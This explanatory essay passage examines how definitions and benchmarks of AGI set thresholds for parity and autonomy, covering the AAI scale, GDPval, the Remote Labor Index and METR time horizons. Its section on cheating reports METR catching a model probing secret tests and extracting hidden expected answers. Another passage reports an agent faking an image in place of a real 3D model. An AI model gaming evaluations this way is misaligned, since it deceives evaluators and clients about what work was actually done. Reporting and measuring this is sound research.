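The label "baby AGI" is older than the scale and originally referred to a much simpler program. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, traces it to Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle. Nakajima had noticed people asking ChatGPT for business ideas and marketing copy, and he wondered whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could run a company by itself. He built a prototype and posted about it, and a friend named it "babyAGI". Nakajima then realized it would work better as an agent that carries out tasks than as an autonomous founder.

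Kahn calls the script "definitely not AGI" and classes it as a version of AutoGPT, a type of program that feeds GPT-4 a series of linked prompts and gives it a database as memory. Chojecki describes his level 1 as "AutoGPT-class", which would put programs like BabyAGI two levels below "baby AGI". Level 1 requires a system to use at least three tools with 60% success under mild changes. Nakajima's original script might not have met that requirement, because it could not carry out its own plans until other developers extended it.

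So "baby AGI" can mean either a script that people could download in 2023 or a system that must improve itself, add tools and remember a project for a month. A claim to have built one is ambiguous unless the builder specifies which.

### A higher index with a lower level

Chojecki's procedure gives a system the highest level for which it passes every gate. None of the default gates sets a minimum for the index. A worked example, using the table's weights without embodiment (a total of 9.5), shows how far the index and the level can diverge.

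For a system exactly on every level 3 threshold, the index is

(0.75² × 0.50² × 0.70³ × 0.60 × 0.40<sup>1.5</sup>)<sup>1/9.5</sup> ≈ 0.60.

A second system scores 0.95 on every axis except coordination, where it scores 0.45. Its index is

(0.95<sup>8.5</sup> × 0.45)<sup>1/9.5</sup> ≈ 0.88.

The second system fails level 3 because that level requires 0.50 on coordination. But its index is higher than that of a system exactly on every level 4 threshold, whose index is about 0.79. A company could therefore truthfully advertise that its product has a higher index than a "full AGI", even if the product doesn't qualify as a "baby AGI".

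Chojecki offers a correction for uneven profiles, which multiplies the index by the square root of the lowest score divided by the median score. This lowers the system that is weak at coordination from 0.88 to 0.60, below the system at the level 4 thresholds, which drops only to 0.67. But the system at the level 3 thresholds falls to 0.45, so the system that is weak at coordination still ranks above it, despite failing level 3. People should use the axis scores instead of the index for anything that depends on the level.

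### Where the gates clash

Scripted automation at level 0 needs an autonomy score of 0.95, while full AGI needs only 0.90. The thresholds differ because the test batteries do. The script runs workflows written in advance, while full AGI has to handle open-ended work. Both thresholds may be sensible, but the scores can't be compared directly, and a buyer who hears that a product has an autonomy score of 0.95 learns little without knowing the tasks.

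The tool axis changes its unit between levels. At levels 2 to 4 it is a score between 0 and 1. At levels 0 and 1, Chojecki presumably uses the same symbol for the number of tools, because level 1 requires at least 3, which no score could reach, and level 0 requires at most 1, which every score would meet.

The paper's two statements of the generality gate for full AGI could lead to different verdicts. The text requires parity with professionals "across all task families", while the table requires a generality score of 0.90. Generality is based on the share of families in which a system does well enough. To score 0.90, a system would need to do well enough in 90% of families if the anchors are 0 and 1, but only 74% if they are 0.2 and 0.8. If a contract cited the paper without saying which version applied, the parties could end up in court over whether a system that did everything well except,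 say, law and medicine met the gate.

Some systems have no level. Levels 0 and 1 require a self-revision score of exactly zero, while level 2 requires a positive score and a pass on the maintenance test. An agent that has made one useful change to itself but breaks when a website changes its layout fits none of these levels, though it could qualify for level 1 if it stopped revising itself.

The improvement gate also requires evaluators to calculate κ separately for each task family, which the index doesn't allow. κ is the slope of the index, and the index includes generality, a count of the families a system has mastered that is meaningless within a single family. Evaluators could instead use the average quality of work in the family, which the paper defines, but that score and the index may improve at very different rates.

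*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) presents a second version of the scale, sixteen days after the first. It describes the levels in words, gives no thresholds and, like the first, contains no data. Level 0, which had required autonomy of 0.95, now consists of non-autonomous systems that need human oversight at every step. Self-improvement, which had defined level 2, now defines level 4. The index becomes a list of scores, one for each family of abilities, each being the system's worst result on any battery in that family. κ becomes improvement per unit of time, so a company could raise it by spending faster. A claim that a system is at "AAI level 3" could therefore refer to a full set of numeric gates or to a one-line description of agents that plan, learn and adapt.

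### A score with a ceiling

Levels 3 and 4 require the index to keep rising at a minimum rate, but the index can't exceed 1. A system with an index of *C* can keep up the rate κ* for at most (1 − *C*)/κ* units of resource. The best of Chojecki's imaginary systems improves by 0.012 per unit, a rate that would take a system from 0.60 to the ceiling in about 33 units. A system that equalled the experts on every axis would score 1 on each and could not improve, so its κ would be zero and it would fail levels 2, 3 and 4.

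Chojecki notes that scores become compressed near the ceiling and describes an optional version that measures progress by the logit of the index, log(*C*/(1 − *C*)). Here *C*/(1 − *C*) is the odds, so an index of 0.60 corresponds to odds of 1.5. Equal steps on the logit scale multiply the odds by the same factor. If the odds double at every step, the index goes from 0.60 to 0.75, 0.86, 0.92 and 0.96 without ever reaching 1, so a system can improve at a constant rate on the logit scale forever.

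This solves only part of the problem, because the later steps soon become too small for evaluators to distinguish from measurement error. The index can also reach exactly 1, where the logit is infinite, because results above the upper anchor count as 1. Chojecki keeps his original gates, and even his optional ones require the ordinary κ to reach κ* at levels 3 and 4. A simpler fix would be to exempt systems near the ceiling from the improvement gate.

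### Does baby AGI grow into superintelligence?

Chojecki also presents a theorem that a level 3 system will reach level 4 and then level 5 after using a finite amount of resources. A level 5 system must, among other things, outperform teams of experts in every task family by a statistically significant margin. He regards the theorem as a formal proof of the intuition that, once someone builds a good enough baby AGI, superintelligence is only a matter of time.

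The proof needs much more than a system at level 3. It assumes that the system keeps spending resources above some minimum rate, keeps passing the maintenance and expansion tests, and keeps adding tools and making useful revisions. It also assumes that the system's margin over the experts grows by at least a fixed amount per unit of resource until the margin is large enough, and that its score on every axis below the next threshold also rises by at least a fixed amount per unit. Finally, it assumes that self-improvement speeds up.

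The assumption about the axes already implies most of the conclusion. If *x* is the current score on an axis, θ the next threshold and *m* the smallest gain per unit of resource, the system must reach the threshold within (θ − *x*)/*m* units. For example, a planning score that starts at 0.70 and rises by at least 0.01 per unit reaches 0.90 within 20 units. The same reasoning would show that a child will reach a height of three metres, if we assumed that she grows at least a centimetre a year until she does.

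Continual improvement would not be enough. If the planning score rises by 0.08, then 0.04, then 0.02, with each gain half the one before, it improves forever but never passes 0.86. The theorem excludes such a system by assumption, although flattening curves are common when people or machines learn. The argument about the axes also doesn't depend on starting at level 3, since it would work equally well for a level 1 system whose scores all rose at or above some minimum rate.

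The assumption that self-improvement speeds up has a more serious problem. Chojecki rescales κ to a number κ̄ between 0 and 1 and assumes that

dκ̄/d*R* ≥ *a*(1 − κ̄)<sup>β</sup>, with *a* > 0 and 0 < β < 1,

from the moment the system reaches level 3 onwards. The right-hand side is always positive, so κ never falls. But an index that starts at 0.60 and gains at least 0.01 with every unit of resource would reach 1 within 40 units and then have to keep rising, which is impossible. No system can satisfy the assumption indefinitely, so the theorem as stated applies to nothing. Requiring the growth only until the system meets the level 5 gates would remove the contradiction. The proof would then show that a system reaches superintelligence if its scores keep rising fast enough until it gets there.

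Whether scores would keep rising is an empirical question, and Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, gives reasons for doubt. This later paper describes an agent that produces attempts, scores them with an internal checker and updates itself on the results. A small update raises the expected score on the battery if

ρ > (η*L*/2)(ρ² + 1/SNR<sub>G</sub> + 1/SNR<sub>V</sub>).

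Here ρ measures how well the checker's scores agree with the battery's, η is the size of the update, and *L* limits how sharply the battery score can curve as the agent changes. SNR<sub>G</sub> and SNR<sub>V</sub> are the signal-to-noise ratios of the attempts and of the checking. If η*L* is 0.2 and both ratios are 1, ρ must exceed about 0.20. If both ratios fall to 0.25, ρ must exceed about 0.88.

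Go is a favourable case for self-improvement because its rules determine without error who has won. This let AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, reach superhuman strength by playing against itself. A language model that checks its own answers tends to miss the same kinds of mistakes it makes when answering. Chojecki uses this to explain why simple self-correction usually fails to produce lasting gains.

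He also expects ρ to decline as an agent optimizes for its checker, because the agent may find answers that score well with the checker but not on the battery. He models this decline with a rough formula but doesn't measure it. Once ρ falls too low, the inequality no longer guarantees improvement, although improvement may still happen. Chojecki concludes that sustained progress requires periodically refreshing or strengthening the checker, for instance with new human data, stronger teacher models or richer checks. κ should measure how an agent improves by its own efforts, but if people have to supply these additions, the improvement is not entirely the agent's own.

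## Parity with which people, on which tasks?

The AAI scale compares machines with typical adults, professionals or teams of experts, depending on the level. Other definitions use other groups, and changing either the people or the tasks can change whether a machine qualifies, even if its answers stay the same.

### Adults, skilled adults and top professionals

Google DeepMind researchers first ranked systems against people with the relevant skill. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) describes an "Emerging" system as equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. A "Competent" AGI must reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system must outperform everyone. The paper classed ChatGPT and its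 rivals of September 2023 as Emerging AGI because they were competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most tasks.

How strict these levels are depends on who counts as skilled. For writing in English, Morris and colleagues would compare a system with adults who are literate and fluent in the language, which includes most adults in Britain. For accountancy, the group could be everyone who can keep a ledger or only qualified accountants. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because its pictures are better than most people can draw, but their own rule seems to require comparing it with people who can draw.

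In 2026, Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, chose the broader group of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They want the group to include the full range of human ability, but also to have the knowledge and skills that usually develop through schooling.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much more demanding comparison group. It reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong forecasting record. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system is compared with how well professionals performed in 2025, and it may cost up to five times as much to run as equivalent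 human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047. People who quote these years often omit the condition. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, so the chance passes 50% between those years.

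A footnote in the same article instead describes the target as beating the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best human is harder to beat than the 90th-percentile professional, so a forecaster who used the footnote's description might well choose a later year.

### One set of scores, opposite verdicts

Suppose a gate requires a system to match or beat the reference person on at least four of five tasks. These scores are invented and are out of 100. The specialists are an accountant, a lawyer, a teacher, a pharmacist and a translator.

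| Task | System | Median adult | Median specialist | 90th-percentile specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconcile a shop's accounts | 70 | 35 | 78 | 90 |
| Find the risky clauses in a lease | 74 | 45 | 80 | 92 |
| Plan a week of primary-school lessons | 76 | 50 | 72 | 88 |
| Check a drug chart for errors | 66 | 20 | 85 | 95 |
| Translate a business letter into Spanish | 81 | 5 | 86 | 96 |

The system beats the median adult on all five tasks and passes. It beats the median specialist only at planning lessons, so it fails. It beats the 90th-percentile specialist on none of them.

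A system can rank at a high percentile among adults in general and still be worse than every specialist. In a sample of 1,000 adults that includes ten accountants, a system that reconciles accounts better than the 990 non-accountants but worse than all ten accountants is at the 99th percentile. A firm that needs an accountant would still do better to hire any of the ten.

A test of whether a machine has the same range of abilities as ordinary people should compare it with ordinary people. A test of whether it can replace a pharmacist should compare it with pharmacists, because the median adult isn't allowed to check prescriptions.

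### Ten faculties and a profile

Burnell and colleagues avoid job titles and measure mental abilities. Eight of their ten faculties are building blocks:

- Perception: taking in and processing sensory information, including images and sound. They also count text, which AI systems receive directly instead of by reading it.
- Generation: producing text, speech, movements and actions on a computer.
- Attention: focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions.
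- Learning: acquiring knowledge and skills through experience, study or instruction.
- Memory: storing and retrieving information over time.
- Reasoning: drawing valid conclusions by applying logical principles.
- Metacognition: knowing about and controlling one's own thinking.
- Executive functions: planning, suppressing unhelpful responses and switching flexibly between ideas.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these abilities at once. A system may use any internal method, because the framework covers only what the system can do.

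Their protocol uses a wide range of tasks, some of which isolate a single faculty so that a failure points to a particular weakness. The tasks should vary in format, because a system may be good at multiple choice and bad at open questions on the same subject. They should also vary in how hard people find them, since some tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines. An independent third party would audit both the tasks and the results.

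People would get the same instructions, worked examples, response format and tools as the system. Evaluators would combine each participant's results within a faculty, either by simple aggregation or with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates ability while accounting for each question's difficulty. The resulting profile has ten positions, each with a margin of error, whereas the psychometric definition by Hendrycks and colleagues combines a system's abilities into a single AGI score.

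The researchers think a system below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten would match "at least 50% of the human sample". That is true of each faculty separately, but the system may beat different people at memory than at reasoning. If the ten abilities were unrelated, a system exactly at the median on each would beat only about one person in 1,024 at everything (½ multiplied by itself ten times). Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be higher, though still below half.

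The problem nearly disappears at very high thresholds. If a system outperforms 99% of people on each of the ten faculties, at most 1% can match or beat it on any given faculty, so at most 10% can match or beat it on at least one. The system therefore outperforms at least 90% of people on all ten.

The framework has no results yet, and the profiles in the paper are for hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many good tests of other faculties are public, so developers' training data may contain the answers. The researchers also don't yet know how much a weakness in a given faculty matters in practice. A system that cannot plan would presumably do badly on long projects, but how badly still has to be measured. They recommend also testing a system on the actual work before deploying it.

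### Where the tasks come from

Exam questions are the easiest tasks to obtain, and they come with marking schemes and often with the scores of thousands of people. But those people studied for the exam, so choosing an exam makes people who prepared for it the reference group before anyone has considered which group to use.

Novel puzzles have no specialists to compare a machine with. ARC-AGI-3, for instance, puts people and machines into unfamiliar environments and measures how efficiently they act. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying that the model beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. This is evidence of parity in new environments, but an employer would need further evidence that the ability carries over to work such as handling insurance claims.

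Tasks drawn from occupations are closer to real work. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. In one task, a supervisor at a private investigation firm turns two field reports and some images into a report on an insurance claim. Human judges compare the machine's work with a professional's. Gizmodo reported that the judges came from the same fields as the professionals and did not know which work was whose.

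The Remote Labor Index uses projects that people have already been paid to complete. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 of them, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each consists of the client's brief, the necessary files and the work the freelancer delivered. One project was a 3D model of earbuds with five product animations, and another was an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments.

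Real projects still don't make a representative sample of remote work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started with Upwork's 64 categories and removed those that needed physical labour, a long wait for results or files that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser. That left 43 categories, of which 23 appear in the final set. They excluded tutoring because it involves talking to the client, and project management because it involves a team. A system could complete every project in the index and still be unable to do some of the most common kinds of remote work.

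Morris and colleagues argue that no list of tasks can be complete and that testers should keep adding new ones. To show that a system is not AGI, a tester needs to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Once testers can find only very specialized failures, they could treat the system as general for practical purposes.

### Why one test gives 74% and another 4%

Brand and Burnham (2026) compared these two tests with APEX-Agents, a third test of professional work, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI. The best scores are from February 2026.

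| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them and made them hard for models | Freelancers had done them for clients |
| Type of work | Mostly research and writing | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | Mostly visual and audio work |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Who marks the work | People, against a professional's work | An AI model, against a list of required facts | People, against a freelancer's work |
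| Best score | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The gap between 74% and 4% is nearly as wide when the same model takes both tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest effort setting. On Scale Labs' public leaderboard for the *Remote Labor Index* (RLI), it scored 2.5% at medium effort. More effort might have raised the RLI score, but hardly by 68 points.

Brand and Burnham partly attribute the low success rates on the Remote Labor Index to the length of its projects, but later evidence makes this less likely. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* grouped the projects by how long they took people and found that the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The best score on APEX-Agents was also far below GDPval's, even though APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three tests. That comparison is rough because the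 two tests are marked differently.

Mazeika and colleagues' other explanation, that models are worse with images, sound and video than with text, fits the evidence better. The failures they describe include an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes, and a house whose appearance changed from one picture to the next. The agents did best at tasks such as making sound effects, designing logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts. The rate would probably have been much higher if the index had been built mainly from reports and charts.

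The tests also differ in what counts as success. On GDPval, a judge picks the better piece of work or calls a tie. On the Remote Labor Index, three evaluators decide by majority whether the machine's work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. About 18% of the machines' deliverables in the first round had problems a client couldn't accept, such as corrupted or empty files.

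GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% on GDPval consists of 60% wins and 14% ties, while GPT-5.2's 71% consists of 50% wins and 21% ties. Only GPT-5.2 Pro would meet a threshold that required wins on 55% of tasks, although the two totals are similar. The 74% is the share of tasks on which the model won or tied, not the share of professionals it outperforms. If a machine and a professional were equally good, and judges called a tie on a share *t* of tasks, the machine would win or tie on (1 + *t*)/2 of them, or 57% with 14% ties. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% is well above this, which suggests that judges preferred its work overall on these tasks.

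An AI equal to human freelancers would not score 100% on the Remote Labor Index either. A second freelancer given the same briefs would surely do some projects worse than the first. The freelancers also chose which past work to sell to the researchers, and may have chosen work they were proud of. A fair threshold for parity would be the score other competent freelancers would get, which could be well below 100%.

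### The latest results

Scores on both tests have risen quickly. In the first published GDPval results, which covered 220 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first with wins or ties on 47.6%, according to Gizmodo. By February 2026, the best rate had reached 74%. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval, which Claude Opus 4.8 led in June 2026 with 1,890 points. That score can't establish parity with people because it comes from comparing models with one another.

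The best rate on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% in October 2025. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety published results for three newer models: 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. All three predate GPT-6 Astra. The increase isn't purely a gain in the models' ability, because the conditions had also improved since the first round. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project, more professional software and a second AI agent to criticize its work. Because Fable 5 costs more to run, it also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two.

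The Decoder reported an initial rate of 16.1% for Fable 5. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. Whether it met a 15% threshold would therefore have depended on how the evaluators treated the missing projects.

The choice of judge matters even more. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its average rate for older models matched the human average. It then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9% where people gave 6.25%, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8% where people gave 8.33%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a room, although its 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this. The automated judge still ranked the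 models in roughly the right order, so it could help researchers follow progress, but at a threshold of 15% it would pass two models that human judges would fail.

### What may the human use?

Burnell and colleagues would give people the same tools as the AI system. They point out that tools can change what a test measures. If the system may search the internet, a question about a historical event no longer tests its memory. Letting people search too makes the comparison fairer, but it then compares how well each can search.

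Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people compared with an AI should have AI tools themselves, and suggest it may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative. Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters, let the human consult experts on various topics. Their AGI must compete with a human from the top 5% who has this help, and must pass as human when questioned by judges who are trying to unmask it.

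Parity is harder to interpret when people may use the system being tested. A translator could tie with the system by submitting its translation unchanged, and would lose only if her edits made it worse. The comparison therefore measures whether people still add anything to the system's work, which is useful for employers to know. But a system could be better than every unaided translator and still fail to beat translators who use it. The Forecasting Research Institute partly avoids this problem by comparing systems with professionals' performance in 2025, though some professionals were already using AI by then.

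People and machines have different tools on the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham note that programs such as Photoshop and Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux desktops that some agents used, so those agents had to use less capable alternatives. Some agents could use image, voice and video generators, which many of the freelancers probably didn't have when they did the work. It is hard to say which side benefits overall, and it likely differs between a logo and an architectural plan.

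### Most of what?

Other definitions are as vague as the "most" in OpenAI's charter. The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, uses "virtually all cognitive tasks", and a reader of its blog objected that it had not defined "virtually". Morris and colleagues expect the right share of tasks to be very high but probably not 100%, since generally intelligent people can't do everything either.

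Even an exact percentage depends on how tasks are weighted. Suppose an office has 50 bookkeeping jobs that take 12 hours each at $20 an hour, and 200 legal queries that take two hours each at $90 an hour. A system that matches the staff at all the bookkeeping and none of the legal work has reached parity on 20% of the work if the office counts tasks, 25% if it counts wages and 60% if it counts hours, so it does "most" of the work only by the last measure.

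Another disadvantage of using wages as weights is that automation can change them. If the system is so cheap that bookkeepers' pay falls to $10 an hour, its share of the wages drops from 25% to about 14%, even though its abilities haven't changed. A gate that uses wages therefore needs to fix them at a particular year's level.

The same problem exists in real data. The median project in the Remote Labor Index cost $200 but the mean was about $633, so the cheaper half of the projects accounts for at most 16% of the total value. A system that completed only that half would have a rate of 50% by project and at most 16% by value. Mazeika and colleagues report that in the first round of tests, xAI's Grok 4 completed 2.1% of projects and OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 1.7%, but GPT-5's projects were worth $1,180 and Grok 4's $858, out of a possible $143,991. Grok 4 completed about five projects and GPT-5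 about four, so a single project could have reversed the ranking by number of projects or the ranking by value.

Weighting the projects by hours would give yet another result. Half the projects took freelancers 11.5 hours or less, but the mean was 28.9 hours, so the shorter half contains at most 20% of the total working time. This may matter less than it seems for current models, since their success rates don't fall as the projects get longer, but it would matter a great deal for a system that could do only short jobs.

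The Forecasting Research Institute requires success in every mainly non-physical occupation, so nobody has to decide whether lawyers count for more than bookkeepers. However, someone still has to weight the tasks within each occupation to determine whether a system can do 90% of them, and the result now depends on how the list divides occupations. A system that can handle 95% of all legal tasks would pass if "lawyer" is a single occupation, but could fail if the list separates patent lawyers from divorce lawyers and the system's failures are all in patent law.

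## How much unaided work shows autonomy?

Parity tests compare finished work, so they can miss how much help the worker had. A trainee bookkeeper may produce correct accounts after her manager has answered six questions and fixed two mistakes, but she hasn't shown that she could do them alone. A gate for autonomy is supposed to capture this difference. It can measure how many actions a system takes in a row without interruption, how long a task it can complete, or how much of a workflow it does without human help.

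### Actions, hours and shares

On the AAI scale, an agent's raw score on a task is its number of uninterrupted actions divided by the cap, with a maximum of 1. The formula doesn't include whether the agent succeeded at the task.

Suppose three agents attempt a job that takes a bookkeeper two hours. The cap is 200 actions, the anchors are 0 and 1, and none of the agents asks for help. The concise agent finishes correctly in 40 actions. The wordy agent rereads every invoice, writes itself a note after each step and finishes correctly in 160. The lost agent uses all 200 actions without making progress and leaves the accounts wrong.

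| | Concise agent | Wordy agent | Lost agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAI autonomy score | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Length of task completed | 2 hours | 2 hours | None |
| Share of the job completed without help | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The wordy agent passes the 0.75 autonomy threshold for "baby AGI", and the lost agent passes the threshold for "full AGI". The concise agent, the one a firm would want, fails both. Other axes would probably keep the lost agent from reaching either level, but they wouldn't raise the concise agent's autonomy score.

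Chojecki includes the cap to stop very long runs from inflating the score, and suggests setting it separately for each domain. With a cap of 40, all three agents would score 1, so the wordy agent would lose its advantage. But the lost agent would still get full marks, and the concise agent would lose points on any shorter job in the same battery. Chojecki also advises evaluators to report the share of tasks completed without human intervention. That figure would identify the lost agent, but none of his gates uses it.

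An agent can also do most of a workflow without doing much at a time on its own. Suppose that closing a firm's books takes 20 hours, divided into 120 ten-minute steps. An agent that does 114 of the steps, with a person starting each one, has done 95% of the workflow but has never done more than ten minutes' worth of work alone at a time. Another agent that completes a single eight-hour portion alone and nothing else has done only 40% of the workflow, but it might be much more useful to a firm whose staff are away for the day.

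Even the share of unaided work can be measured in a way that rewards wordiness. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of evaluation methods, lists two ways to calculate how often a supervisor has to approve, undo or correct something, either per task or per step. If the concise and wordy agents each need one correction, they have the same rate per task. But the concise agent needs help once in 40 steps and the wordy one once in 160, so the wordy agent looks four times as independent when interventions are counted per step.

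### From human hours to a time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete. It estimates this length, called the time horizon, in four steps.

1. METR assembles software tasks, some of which take a person seconds and others many hours. Skilled people attempt them, and the time they need when they succeed becomes the task's length. For some tasks METR has only an estimate.
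2. It runs the model on the tasks, usually several times each, and records how often the model succeeds.
3. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success for a task of any length.
4. It finds the length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

One way to write the curve is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is exactly one half.

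A time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against mistaking it for continuous runtime. A model with a five-hour horizon might take twenty minutes to finish a task that takes a person five hours, and a slower model doesn't get a longer horizon by running all night.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. On the original task suite, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. These two figures imply a *k* of about 0.58, which is enough to calculate the rest of the curve.

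| Required success rate | Longest task for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | About 7 minutes |
| 99% | About 7 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations from a fitted curve, so they are much less reliable than the first two. But they show why "it can do half a day's work by itself" and "it can be trusted with half a day's work" are different claims. The curve also implies that the model would sometimes succeed at tasks longer than its horizon, including about 43% of eight-hour tasks and 22% of forty-hour tasks. METR has since changed its tasks and, in March 2026, corrected its analysis, so its newer figures for the same model differ.

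The right success rate for an autonomy gate depends on how easily someone can detect a failure. If an automatic test can recognize a correct program, an agent that succeeds half the time can try again. Four independent attempts would give it a 94% chance of at least one success, though the chance is lower if the agent tends to fail at the same tasks every time. If no such test exists, half of the finished work is wrong and a person has to check all of it, so the agent still needs human help after it finishes. For such work, a 50% horizon seems far too generous a measure of autonomy.

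### When the model cheats

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness, the software that supplies a model's prompts and tools. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model used code hidden in its interim submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

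METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. The standard method counts any cheating that METR misses as success. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The largest estimate far exceeds the lengths at which METR trusts its tasks. METR also suspects that how often a model cheats depends partly on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks.

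Some uncertainty is normal. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350, so the upper end was less than five times the lower end. For Sol, the upper end is eight times the lower end with the standard method, and nearly 900 times when METR discards the attempts.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A threshold based only on a time horizon would have excluded this evidence.

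Counting cheating as failure is the most sensible of the three methods for a threshold on unaided work. A client who asked for a working program hasn't received one if the agent has only found out what the tests check, and somebody would have to watch for such cheating. The method may underestimate what the agent can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. That would matter more for early warning of dangerous abilities than for deciding whether to leave the agent alone with a job.

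The standard estimate would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But METR estimated only that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was "at least" 16 hours, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as near the upper end of what METR can measure without new tasks. METR's test suite contains few tasks that long. As of early October 2026, METR does not appear to have published a time horizon for any newer model.

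### OpenAI's research intern

METR's tasks also leave out much of what researchers do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) contrasts fine-tuning a small language model with coordinating five projects at once in a million-line codebase without a clear criterion for success. AI companies can observe this kind of work directly, and two published their own measurements in September 2026.

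OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes a task length but no success rate, and it doesn't require the system to work alone. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

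OpenAI also measured how often its agents succeed at tasks that researchers give them. It used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

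OpenAI's agents would have failed a hypothetical gate that required them to complete at least half of all four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Fewer than half of their successes on these tasks were unaided, so they would have failed even if they had succeeded at every task. If their actual success rate was 70%, for instance, they completed fewer than 35% of the tasks without help.

The agents might do better in a test where nobody was allowed to step in. A researcher may interrupt because she is impatient or has changed her mind about what she wants, and the agent might have finished without her. OpenAI itself thinks agents still need significant human steering to succeed, especially at complex tasks. It could find out how much of the steering was necessary by letting agents work on a random sample of tasks without intervention and comparing the results.

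OpenAI also reported that, by mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, with a workday defined as eight hours. The figure measures how long agents run, so a slow, wordy agent would raise it. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly points out that it shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

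### What "leads" means at Anthropic

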